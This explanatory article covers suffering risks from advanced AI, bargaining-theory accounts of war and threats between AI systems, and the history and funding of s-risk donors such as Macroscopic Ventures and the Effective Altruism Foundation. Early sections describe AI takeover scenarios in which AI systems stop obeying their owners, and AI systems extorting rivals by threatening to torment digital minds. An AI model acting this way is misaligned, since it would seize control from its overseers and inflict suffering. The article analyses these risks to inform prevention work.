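# Suffering risks and conflict between AI systems as a minority priority among AI safety donors

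## Suffering risks, conflict between AI systems, and how they differ from AI takeover

AI safety donors mostly want to prevent AI systems from escaping human control and killing or disempowering humanity. A few give priority to suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, and to destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. Such a conflict could waste much of what both sides value, and it could also cause suffering on that scale.

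### The terms

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. In the standard AI scenario, a system far more capable than people pursues some unrelated goal, such as building as many computers as it can, and kills everyone as a side effect. Extinction risk is one kind of existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

AI takeover happens when AI systems with goals of their own take control from humans against their will. This could happen without anyone dying. For example, AI systems that run a country's factories, banks and weapons could stop obeying their owners and leave the population alive but powerless.

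An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far", as Sotala and Gloor define it in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). For example, a civilisation might run trillions of simulated minds as cheap labour and keep them in distress for most of their existence. An older definition, in David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), requires suffering that is significant relative to the future suffering we should expect and can influence. That essay, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research charity then called the Foundational Research Institute, credits the writer Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* still starts from the older definition. If we already expect enormous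 future suffering, an event with more suffering than all of history might meet the 2017 definition but not the older one.

Suffering risks could be so large because humanity might settle space. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would exceed all past suffering on Earth. These figures are estimates of what physics might permit, not forecasts. They matter mainly to people who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

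### Suffering with and without a takeover

An AI takeover does not necessarily lead to an s-risk. An AI system could kill everyone quickly and fill the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing. The same takeover would become an s-risk if the machinery included worker robots that can suffer.

Large-scale suffering can also arise when AI systems do exactly what their owners want. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with aligned artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities that shares its owner's goals) and mind uploading, which would copy him into a computer and let him rule forever. The AI would obey the dictator, and nobody would be left to restrain him.

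An s-risk can also occur in a future that is good overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Happy beings outnumber unhappy ones ten billion to one, and humanity has fulfilled its potential by most standards, but the suffering is still vast. The essay classes this event as an s-risk but not an existential risk.

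### Who has reason to care

Many people who work on s-risks hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *About us* page that its staff believe large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. One way to express the strength of such a view is an exchange rate, the amount of happiness a person thinks would make up for a given amount of suffering. Suffering-focused views set that rate high or hold that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering.

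Concern about s-risks does not depend on weighing suffering much more heavily than happiness. Sotala and Gloor consider other moral theories and sort bad futures by how much of the population suffers. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically, would want to avoid a future in which a small fraction of an immense population suffers terribly, though they might accept it in exchange for far more happiness. They would always reject a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. Someone who thinks in terms of rights can object that a mind trapped in torment has lost its autonomy. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would put the victims first.

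The two authors also appeal to the ordinary idea of a fate worse than death. In a survey they cite, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients judged conditions such as incontinence or dependence on a feeding tube to be worse than dying. The patients were mostly imagining these conditions, and the step from one person's life to a civilisation's is an analogy. Still, it makes it plausible that most people would not rank extinction as the worst outcome. How much to spend on each danger is harder to decide, partly because measures against one risk may increase another, as Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*.

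### Routes from AI to large-scale suffering

The Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity that then housed the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote in its plans for 2020 that s-risks might arise "by malevolence, by accident, or in the course of conflict". DiGiovanni divides them slightly differently, into intended harm, harm that is a by-product of other goals, and harm from natural processes that no agent directs.

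Suffering could arise by accident in digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences, if such programs are possible. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to steer behaviour, since evolution arrived at it. An AI system that designs worker robots might also use pain if it were the most efficient method, and a system with no rivals would have no strategic need for empathy. An AI system might also run detailed simulations of people to study their psychology and then delete them, or simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including all the animal suffering involved.

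An AI system with good intentions could still cause suffering. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space means the loss of 10^14 potential lives. A utilitarian AI system that took this estimate literally might send out robots that suffer rather than delay to design painless ones. A system with a slightly wrong version of human values could also be worse than one with a completely alien goal, because a system that represents what people value also has the information needed to produce the opposite.

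These risks depend on what suffering requires, which nobody knows. An indifferent AI system would unintentionally create huge numbers of sufferers if simple algorithms can suffer, but fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model. The historical evidence on whether technology increases suffering is also mixed. Industrial farming, which slaughtered 68 billion animals in 2012, multiplied suffering because it was a cheap way to make food. But Sotala and Gloor also report the argument that people are more lazy than cruel, so cheaper meat grown from cells could end industrial farming.

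The route through malevolence requires someone who wants others to suffer, or at least does not mind. Althaus and Baumann describe such people using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that people with these traits often reach power, take more risks and are readier to make threats, and that AI systems might inherit some of the same dispositions. Their historical cases are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. They acknowledge that biographers may see a sadist more readily in a leader who has already killed millions, and they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wars, extremism and other broad dangers "fairly weak".

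The Effective Altruism Foundation regarded conflict as one of the most important and neglected sources of suffering risk. It judged that threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". The foundation gave no probability for this. The argument for this judgment rests on bargaining theory.

### Why rational parties may still fight

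Wars recur even though two rational opponents should always do better by agreeing in advance to the outcome a war would have produced and avoiding the losses that fighting brings to both sides. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made this puzzle the starting point for much later work on conflict, including work on AI.

His example has two parties dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any split between 30/70 and 70/30. In general, if party A wins with probability p and the parties' costs are c_A and c_B (as shares of the prize), the acceptable shares for A run from p − c_A to p + c_B. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal.

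The result assumes that the prize is divisible, the parties are not risk-seeking, and there is one true probability of victory, even if the parties disagree about it. Under these assumptions, Fearon found two ways rational parties can still fail to reach a deal.

One reason bargaining can fail is private information. If each side is sure it would win, each values fighting at 100 − 20 = 80 and accepts nothing less, but no split of 100 gives both sides 80. An agreement remains possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 140 per cent. The parties could in principle share what they know, but each gains by bluffing. If A persuades B that A would win 70 per cent of the time, the range of shares for A rises from 30–70 to 50–90. B knows this, so it discounts A's claims even when they are true. Offering proof can also weaken a party, since revealing a cyberattack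 it has prepared lets its opponent repair the weakness.

The other is a promise that nobody can trust. Suppose that the prize is something the stronger side can seize later, such as territory or computing capacity. The odds are even today, but next year A will have a 95 per cent chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 75 to A, so B can hope to keep at most 25. B could even lose everything without a fight, because fighting would cost it more than it could expect to win. A would promise B half for ever, but nothing would hold A to that promise once it was strong. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B attacks. Fearon attributes such a preventive war to the missing guarantee, because the shift in power is not enough to cause it by itself.

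He also considered whether conflict arises because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but found this explanation weaker, since parties can usually add side payments or draw lots. Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are really commitment problems, because a lottery for a throne only works if the loser accepts the result.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to a war between humans and AI systems. He expects both failures to be common because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly. His subject is a form of takeover risk, but the same conditions could hold between two AI systems that each obey a different owner. This is a multi-agent risk, meaning it comes from how several AI systems interact and not only from the faults of one, so making every system loyal to its owner would not remove it.

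AI systems might also be better than states at avoiding war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes how a system could let its opponent inspect a copy of it, or how the two could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. One reason for doubt is that, early in the development of such systems, strategic pressure may make these steps too risky to attempt. Firm commitments can also backfire. If each side irrevocably commits to demanding 60% of a prize before it learns what the other has done, they will fight over a prize they could have shared.

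### What threats add

In the simple example, a fight destroys 40 of a prize worth 100. The loss is bounded because the damage is a by-product that neither party wants to increase. A party that makes threats, by contrast, chooses whatever damage the other side dreads most.

Suppose A demands the whole prize of 100 and threatens B with a harm that B counts as a loss of 1,000, while carrying out the threat would lose A only 5. If B believes the threat, B does better to give in, and A takes the prize without carrying out the threat. But B may doubt the threat or have resolved never to give in. If A has bound itself in advance to make the threat credible, A then carries it out, and B loses ten times the value of the prize. If this happens in only one case out of twenty, B's expected loss is 50, more than the 40 that an ordinary fight destroys. The ability to make binding commitments would make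 treaties possible, but it also makes such threats more credible.

A capable AI system could create digital minds and threaten to torment them in order to extort an opponent who cares about the suffering of others. The threatened minds would have no say in the bargaining. Sotala and Gloor list this form of extortion among the routes to an s-risk. They also warn against designing an AI system to fall back on the goal of reducing suffering if its main goal fails, since rival systems would then have a reason to create suffering in order to coerce it. It is uncertain how often a rational system would carry out a failed threat, since it gains nothing from the act itself and there is little point in threatening someone known never to give in. Research on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a bargaining situation is played that leave no party worse off than under the original play,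 is aimed at reducing the harm when threats do fail.

Few institutions have paid for work on these problems. One is Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 that was called the Center for Emerging Risk Research until 2022 and then Polaris Ventures. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists it as a donor, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn largely funds the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. Recipients include the Center on Long-Term Risk and its former parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation. The Cooperative AI Foundation and a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University work on cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems better at reaching outcomes that benefit all parties.

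## Macroscopic Ventures: where its money came from and what it funds

Ruairi Donnelly, an early employee of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, co-founded Macroscopic Ventures in 2019. Most of its early wealth came from FTX's own digital currency, and it later bought shares in the AI company Anthropic. It prioritizes three dangers that could lead to large-scale suffering: conflict involving AI systems, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and harm to AI systems that may be able to suffer.

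### Three names since 2019

The funder began as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit association in Basel. The center's *Transparency* (2021) lists its board members as Donnelly (president), David Althaus (vice president), Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. Althaus had co-written the 2020 essay on malevolent actors and the 2016 essay that contains the older definition of s-risks. The association's early interests included artificial intelligence, game theory, ethics, and peace and conflict research, according to business-monitor.ch's *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021).

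The association took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the entry *Polaris Ventures* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good). The collapse of FTX cannot explain that change, because FTX did not go bankrupt until four months later. The organisation was still making gifts as Polaris in May 2024 and was publishing as Macroscopic Ventures by 2025.

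Macroscopic Ventures has continued to describe itself in broad terms. When it was called Polaris, it spoke of building "compassion for all sentient beings", and its current mission is to help build "a future guided by reason and compassion". Neither phrase mentions suffering risks. The case for counting it among the s-risk donors is based on its chosen areas, its grantees and Althaus's role.

### Salary exchanged for tokens

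FTX was an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies and kept deposits. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had earlier started Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to the exchange. Donnelly joined Alameda in 2017 as one of its first employees and became FTX's chief of staff when it launched in 2019.

The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises a 2023 report by the Wall Street Journal's bankruptcy service on how Donnelly's charity became rich. When FTX introduced its own currency, FTT, it let early employees buy tokens at 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. At Donnelly's request, FTX exchanged $562,000 of his salary for 11.2 million tokens and sent them to the charity as a grant. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked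 at FTX.

At the opening price, 11.2 million tokens were worth $11.2 million, twenty times the salary Donnelly gave up. If he had taken the salary and donated it in cash, the charity would have received $562,000 at most. Selling so many tokens at once would probably have pushed the price down, so the charity could not have collected $11.2 million on the first day. Still, this one gift produced most of the charity's wealth, according to CryptoPotato's report on the Journal's article.

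Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told the Journal that the tokens replaced his client's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". He also said that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. Halperin's law firm, Mintz, repeats the statement in *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a headline that uses "employee" in place of "insider". Halperin added that Donnelly had intended since joining Alameda to give part of his income to charity, and that a colleague had also donated $30,000 worth of FTT.

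Ownership mattered because FTX's new managers were trying to recover its donations. In December 2022 they said they would arrange for charities and political campaigns to return money that came from FTX, and would sue those that refused. That demand might have covered a gift from FTX to Polaris, but a gift that Donnelly paid for with his wages would be much harder to reclaim. The salary exchange supports the lawyer's account. But the charity's financial statements record the transfer as a grant from FTX, which could have given the managers an argument if they had pursued the money.

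The lawyer's statement also leaves open whether the price was fair to other buyers. Anyone who bought FTT on the open market at or above the opening price paid at least twenty times what FTX's employees had paid a few weeks earlier. Companies often sell shares cheaply to early staff, who accept the risk that the shares will become worthless. Donnelly took a similar risk with his salary, but he waited only weeks for trading to open.

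### The frozen account

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and its customers lost access to their accounts. Reports about Polaris mention both $30 million and $150 million. The likely explanation, from CryptoPotato, is that Polaris had about $150 million in total, of which about $30 million, or 20 per cent, was in its FTX account.

CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* gives the same frozen sum but describes the $150 million as proceeds from token sales. To earn that much, the charity would have had to sell its 11.2 million tokens for an average of more than $13 each. Sales at around $1 could not have raised it, so the figure makes more sense as the value of everything the charity owned.

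CryptoSlate reports that Polaris asked the court to unlock its funds. Donnelly was also trying to sell the rights to the account for cents on the dollar. The buyer would pay immediately and collect whatever the bankruptcy eventually paid out. At 20 cents on the dollar, for example, a $30 million account would have brought in $6 million.

Selling an FTX claim early would have been costly. In October 2024 a court approved a plan that FTX said would repay customers in full, according to Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024). The plan valued deposits at November 2022 prices, which angered some customers because bitcoin had since risen from $16,000 to over $63,000. Even so, a customer with a valid $30 million claim could expect to recover far more than a small fraction of it.

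Some claims took much longer to settle. In June 2026, a court allowed the trust that repays FTX's creditors to cut its reserve for disputed claims by $600 million, after the trust had processed thousands of them (Sullivan, 2026, *FTX Trust Cleared For $600M Disputed Claim Fund Reduction*). No public record appears to show whether Polaris sold its account, was repaid or remained in dispute.

### Rapid changes in wealth

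Earlier versions of the funder's EA Forum entry give its assets at four dates, and press reports on the frozen account give a figure for a fifth.

| Date | Approximate assets | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | |
| Late May 2021 | $350 million | Mostly hard to sell |
| September 2021 | $550 million | Mostly hard to sell |
| July 2022 | $200 million | |
| Early 2023 | $150 million | Includes about $30 million frozen at FTX |

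None of these figures comes with a list of holdings. FTT's price is the most likely cause of the rise in 2021, since most of the charity's wealth came from that token. Its investment in Anthropic cannot explain the rise, because Anthropic raised $124 million from all its investors in May 2021, while the charity's assets had grown by about $305 million since late 2020.

Stated assets fell almost as fast as they had risen, dropping by nearly two-thirds between September 2021 and July 2022, before FTX failed. A charity in this position cannot safely plan its grants around its stated wealth, because it may be unable to sell its holdings before the price falls. A promise of $55 million would have taken a tenth of its assets in September 2021, but more than a quarter by the following July.

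### The shares in Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. At the time of its first funding round, the Series A, Anthropic (2021) described its goal as building AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* lists the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors in that round.

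The charity also invested in Anthropic's Series B round in 2022, which raised $580 million. Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor and listed Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, among the participants. Donnelly's charity was investing beside people he had worked with at FTX and Alameda. Its stake was separate from Bankman-Fried's, which his companies' bankruptcy managers later sold.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $461 million at the Series A to $3 billion at the Series B and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. A planned stock market listing could value the company at $1.33 trillion or more.

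An investment of $1 million at the Series A valuation would have bought about 0.2 per cent of the company. Each later round creates new shares, which reduces earlier investors' percentage. If those rounds had cut the stake by two-thirds, it would have been worth about $700 million in May 2026. With the same reduction, $1 million invested at the Series B valuation would have been worth about $107 million.

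These sums only illustrate the scale of the gain, because neither the size of the charity's investment nor any later sale of its shares appears to be public. If it sold most of them in 2023 to cover its losses at FTX, for instance, it would have missed most of the increase. The EA Forum lists the two rounds under "past investments", which could mean either that the charity bought the shares in the past or that it no longer owns them.

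The investment creates a conflict of interest, because the funder profits from the growth of Anthropic, whose risks its grantees study. If a grantee concluded that AI systems probably suffer in ordinary use and called for limits on how companies may run them, those limits could reduce Anthropic's revenue and the funder's wealth. A grantee who argued for slower AI development would create the same problem.

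In defense of the investment, gains on the shares can pay for research that few other donors support, and a nonprofit has no owners to take the profit. An early investor may also have hoped to help a company that promised to take safety seriously. But the staff who choose the grants would know that some findings could shrink their future budget. Clear rules could reduce this problem, for example by having people with no say over the investments decide on grants that concern Anthropic. Macroscopic Ventures appears to have published no answer to this criticism.

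Other donors to this field have the same conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, who funds most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's Series A. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also took part. A grantee that wanted to avoid money connected to Anthropic would have few large donors left to approach.

### Conflict between AI systems

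The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, lists three areas: conflict, catastrophic misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, and AI welfare.

The work on conflict aims to prevent failed bargaining and threats between AI systems, for example through research on cooperative AI. In 2021 the charity committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and it has also supported the Center on Long-Term Risk.

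The forum entry describes this aim as reducing existential risks from conflict. That covers both a war that kills everyone and one in which AI systems torment digital minds to extort their opponents. Some of the work should help against both. For example, a method that lets two AI systems verify a treaty could prevent either. A donor who cared only about extreme suffering would put more weight on preventing threats than ordinary wars.

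### Malevolent and fanatical people

The second area concerns people who would use powerful AI to rule or harm others. The forum entry mentions two ways to limit the danger. One is compute governance, which means controlling access to the specialised chips needed to train and run advanced AI, for example by requiring a licence for large purchases. The other is information security, which includes protecting a finished AI model from theft.

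Chip controls make it harder for a dictator to build an advanced AI system, and good security makes it harder to steal a model from a company's servers and remove its makers' restrictions. Neither measure does much against a malevolent leader who already has lawful control of the chips and models. This is a serious limit, because the dictators in Althaus and Baumann's essay all ran governments. Chip controls could even help such a leader if they left the leader's government with far more computing power than its rivals.

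The funder's other approach is to address the social causes. In its profile on Idealist, a job site for nonprofits, Macroscopic Ventures lists reducing risks from "fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors" as an area separate from its work on AI. Including fanaticism extends the concern beyond the personality traits that Althaus and Baumann studied. A malevolent ruler may enjoy cruelty, while a fanatical one may take no pleasure in it but consider it a duty. For instance, a regime that believed its enemies deserved endless punishment could use digital minds to carry it out, even if its leaders were kind and honest with their families and friends.

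Grants in this area are less well documented publicly than those for cooperative AI. The forum entry lists the Institute for Law and AI as a past grantee but gives neither the amount nor the purpose of the grant. Research on AI law could help, for example by supporting limits on what officials may do with AI systems, but it could equally serve ordinary safety regulation. Grants to such institutions are therefore weak evidence of how much the funder spends specifically on reducing risks from malevolent people.

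### AI welfare and the endowment at New York University

AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally and how people should treat them if they can. Their work addresses the risk of large-scale suffering caused by accident. Rules would be easier to introduce before industries depend on digital minds, much as industrial farming would have been easier to regulate before it supplied most of the world's meat.

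One of the funder's grantees in this area is the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program at New York University, which began in autumn 2022 and became a permanent centre through a $6 million endowment in May 2024. *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy* (Fogel, 2024) and the university's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2024), both report that Polaris Ventures gave $1 million of this and The Navigation Fund gave $5 million. The EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* describes the fund as a private foundation established in November 2023 with money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

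An endowment usually stays invested, and its owner spends only part of the value each year. If the university spent 4 per cent a year, the full endowment would provide $240,000 annually. About $40,000 of that would come from Polaris's gift, which might cover part of one researcher's salary. The centre studies both animals and AI systems, so only part of the money supports work on AI welfare.

The centre's research includes whether AI could eventually become conscious, and how laws and policies would have to change if it did. Treating unconscious software as though it could suffer may waste money or make people hesitate to switch off a dangerous system, while treating conscious systems as mere tools may cause suffering on a large scale without anyone noticing. A better understanding of consciousness would make both mistakes less likely, but researchers may not reach an answer before companies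 have to decide how to treat their systems.

Greater concern for digital minds could also make threats against them more effective. This gives a donor who funds AI welfare a reason to fund research on resisting threats as well, though it does not make the concern wrong. Macroscopic Ventures supports both kinds of work. Among the known gifts, the two 2021 commitments to cooperative AI total $18 million, compared with $1 million for the endowment.

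### About $30 million in 2025, and up to $100 million a year

According to its EA Forum entry, Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. On Idealist, it says that it has a team of 14, now deploys up to $100 million a year and expects to deploy significantly more in future. The two dollar amounts measure different things, so they can't be used to work out how much its grants have grown.

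The $100 million is an upper limit that covers grants as well as investments, which may return money that the funder can use again. It includes work on animal welfare, AI governance and policy, cooperative AI, AI welfare, and malevolent and fanatical people. For example, if the funder invested $50 million in companies and gave $20 million to animal charities, $30 million would be left for everything else, the same amount as all its reported grants in 2025.

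Even so, the new limit suggests that the funder is much richer than it was after FTX collapsed. At $100 million a year, the $150 million it held in early 2023 would have run out in 18 months. Gains on its Anthropic shares are an obvious possible source of the extra money, but it could also have come from a new donor or other investments.

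## Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation

Open Philanthropy awarded the Effective Altruism Foundation $1,000,000 in July 2019, although it only partly shared the priorities of researchers working on suffering risks. It hoped the grant would encourage the foundation to change its approach. Macroscopic Ventures, by contrast, funds research on suffering risks because it shares the researchers' priorities.

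The grant ran for two years, so it was worth about $500,000 a year, or half of the foundation's planned budget of $994,000 for 2020. Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for effective altruism, investigated the grant with his colleague Claire Zabel. Open Philanthropy counted it as support for the effective altruism community, not as AI safety funding, so a total of the funder's AI safety grants leaves it out. Yet the foundation spent most of its research effort that year on conflicts involving advanced AI systems.

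### Why an ambivalent funder gave the money

In a short passage on its public page about the grant, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, Open Philanthropy says that it also values preventing suffering, but that the foundation's work is speculative and focused on suffering, and could be counterproductive if not communicated carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", although it liked some of the projects without reservation.

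A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and other grantees in the same field to emphasise objectives that different value systems share, such as preventing war between AI systems. That objective appeals both to people who mainly want less suffering and to people who mainly want a large and happy civilisation. An essay arguing that humanity's future will probably be bad on balance would appeal far less to the second group, and might persuade some readers that extinction is nothing to worry about.

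Open Philanthropy does not say which of the foundation's projects troubled it or what harm it feared. The foundation's staff reviewed the page before publication, so the information on it is probably accurate, but it may be more diplomatic than the discussions that led to the grant.

### The guidelines for suffering-focused writers

In the same year, the foundation and Beckstead each wrote guidelines on discussing the long-term future in public. The foundation's were for people who prioritize reducing suffering, and Beckstead's were for other longtermist writers. Both circulated privately until the foundation published them in December 2019.

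Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, wanted to make sure that nobody would read about suffering risks and decide to cause human extinction. They argue that a person is especially likely to do harm if they hold three beliefs together:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should do whatever they calculate will have the best results, even against common-sense morality and the wishes of almost everyone else.
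- People should take their ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who holds only the pessimistic belief might write a gloomy book, but someone who holds all three beliefs might feel obliged to sabotage efforts to prevent extinction. Because the foundation already argued against ignoring common-sense morality and regarded taking ideas seriously as a core part of effective altruism, it decided to reduce advocacy of the pessimistic belief. This reasoning does not require the belief to be false, though the guidelines also state that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect a very positive future.

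Vollmer and colleagues ask writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without dwelling on how bad the future could be. For example, a researcher could explain how two AI systems might verify a treaty without estimating whether the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Writers who discuss that question should "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against their own position. The suggested reading includes Beckstead's doctoral dissertation. Writers should also promote compromise between people with different values, and describe suffering vividly only where their main point requires it.

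These requests cover personal blogs, social media, books, talks and academic publications. Vollmer and colleagues also suggest sharing risky texts privately among researchers instead of posting them online. If cooperation and honesty conflict, they want writers to choose honesty.

The guidelines justify all this partly by self-interest. The foundation thought an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire, could increase suffering, and would ruin the reputation of everyone who works on s-risks. It expected careful writing to build trust, which would bring joint retreats with leading AI researchers and "increased access to large donors".

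### The guidelines for everyone else

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead asks other longtermist writers to take more account of suffering-focused readers. He asks them to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a very bad future, for instance because of conflict between AI systems, and to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He also asks them to state any assumptions these readers might reject, such as the assumption that future lives will be good on average.

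Beckstead also asks writers to describe ways to prevent astronomical harms where appropriate, and he puts this request in bold because it was especially important to the foundation. It applies only if the writer is comfortable with the topic and thinks that raising it could help, the audience is open to unusual ideas, and the writer follows the foundation's guidelines. He also tells writers not to cite work they consider undeserving, and not to treat ideas as more plausible than they think they are.

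Five organisations and four individuals endorsed Beckstead's document. The organisations included Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The individuals were the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman. Their support mattered because they wrote much of what newcomers to longtermism read.

Both documents also reject violence in almost identical words. They rule out robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause, for example. A charity director who lies to donors also does wrong, but the passage does not cover this because it involves no violence. Vollmer and colleagues credit Beckstead with working out these examples, so he contributed at least that part of the foundation's text.

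### What each side gave up

Under these guidelines, a writer who believes that the future will probably contain more suffering than happiness should preferably leave that claim out, or add strong arguments against it if she includes it. A writer who believes that the future will probably be wonderful can say so, as long as he also mentions that this assumes future lives will be good on average and that things could go badly wrong.

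A commenter on the foundation's plans for 2020 objected on the EA Forum that the arrangement requires only suffering-focused writers to hold back a central belief, which weakens the case for their own view. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally give up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, the commenter argued, because they already think it would be terrible. The commenter accepted that the arrangement could help s-risk research by attracting staff and donors, but thought that anyone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics could see it as a loss.

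The Effective Altruism Foundation replied that both documents make similar requests, asking people to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter to others while representing their own views honestly. It also said that balanced arguments would persuade more people within effective altruism. The foundation's earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics had attracted less engagement than its recent workshops and drafts. The commenter agreed with much of this and accepted that the arrangement might be fair, but still saw a difference in how the two sides treated each other's concerns.

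A defender of the guidelines could also argue that it is reasonable to ask pessimists for more restraint because the two beliefs carry different risks. A reader convinced that the future will be terrible may see a reason to end it, while a reader who expects a wonderful future has a reason to protect it.

A standard objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, is that a negative utilitarian should want to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to suffer. In his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), answers that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem. Suppose that everyone alive has 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering between them, a balance of 80. If killing them all made room for new beings with a balance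 of 200, a classical utilitarian would seem to have a reason to do it.

This is a good reply to the claim that only pessimists have to worry about extremists. Beckstead partly accepts the point in his guidelines, where he warns that discussing cosmic stakes alongside consequentialism (the view that only results matter morally) can encourage harmful acts. But his remedy is to cite work on moral uncertainty and cooperation, and he does not ask optimists to say less about how good the future could be.

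### Knutsson's case against the grant

Knutsson (2019), then a doctoral student at Stockholm University, published the most detailed criticism in October of that year. He argues that one of the most powerful funders in the field gave a large sum to the main organisation representing a minority moral view, at about the time that organisation agreed to express the view less often. The funder's investigator had defended an opposing view in his dissertation, which the grantee's guidelines recommended. Few other donors supported suffering-focused research, so a writer who rejected the guidelines risked losing access to much of the available money. Knutsson says he was told, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them.

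If this is right, people who weren't involved are also harmed. Someone who finds few arguments for pessimism in the public literature may conclude that the arguments are weak, when their supporters have agreed to keep quiet. Keeping the guidelines private made this worse, because outsiders could not correct for them.

Knutsson also describes three cases in which the foundation's staff took an interest in what others wrote or said. After a journal accepted Knutsson's paper *The World Destruction Argument*, Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's two executive directors, asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson said no and Torges dropped the matter. Torges also contacted a professor who planned a seminar on whether extinction would be good overall, though Knutsson does not know what Torges said. Jonas Vollmer, the other executive director, told Knutsson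 that he might have discouraged someone from posting on the EA Forum if the post had used the phrase "world destruction".

All three steps were mild, and someone who simply feared inspiring violence might have taken them. Knutsson kept his paper's title, but he had a university position. A researcher who depended on the foundation for a salary would have found it harder to refuse. Some academics were uneasy about endorsing the documents at all. In a message to Knutsson, Torges mentioned reservations at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford University, and GPI is not among the listed endorsers of Beckstead's guidelines.

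Knutsson's essay got a poor reception on the EA Forum. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford called it "very reasonable" to have guidelines that avoid encouraging people to end the world. He also criticised Knutsson for doing too little to verify his claims and not asking the people he accused for their side. One commenter considered publishing confidential correspondence bad practice, and another compared the guidelines to the ethical standards organisations commonly set for sharing research. Someone else thought a shorter, better researched essay on the same themes could have been valuable.

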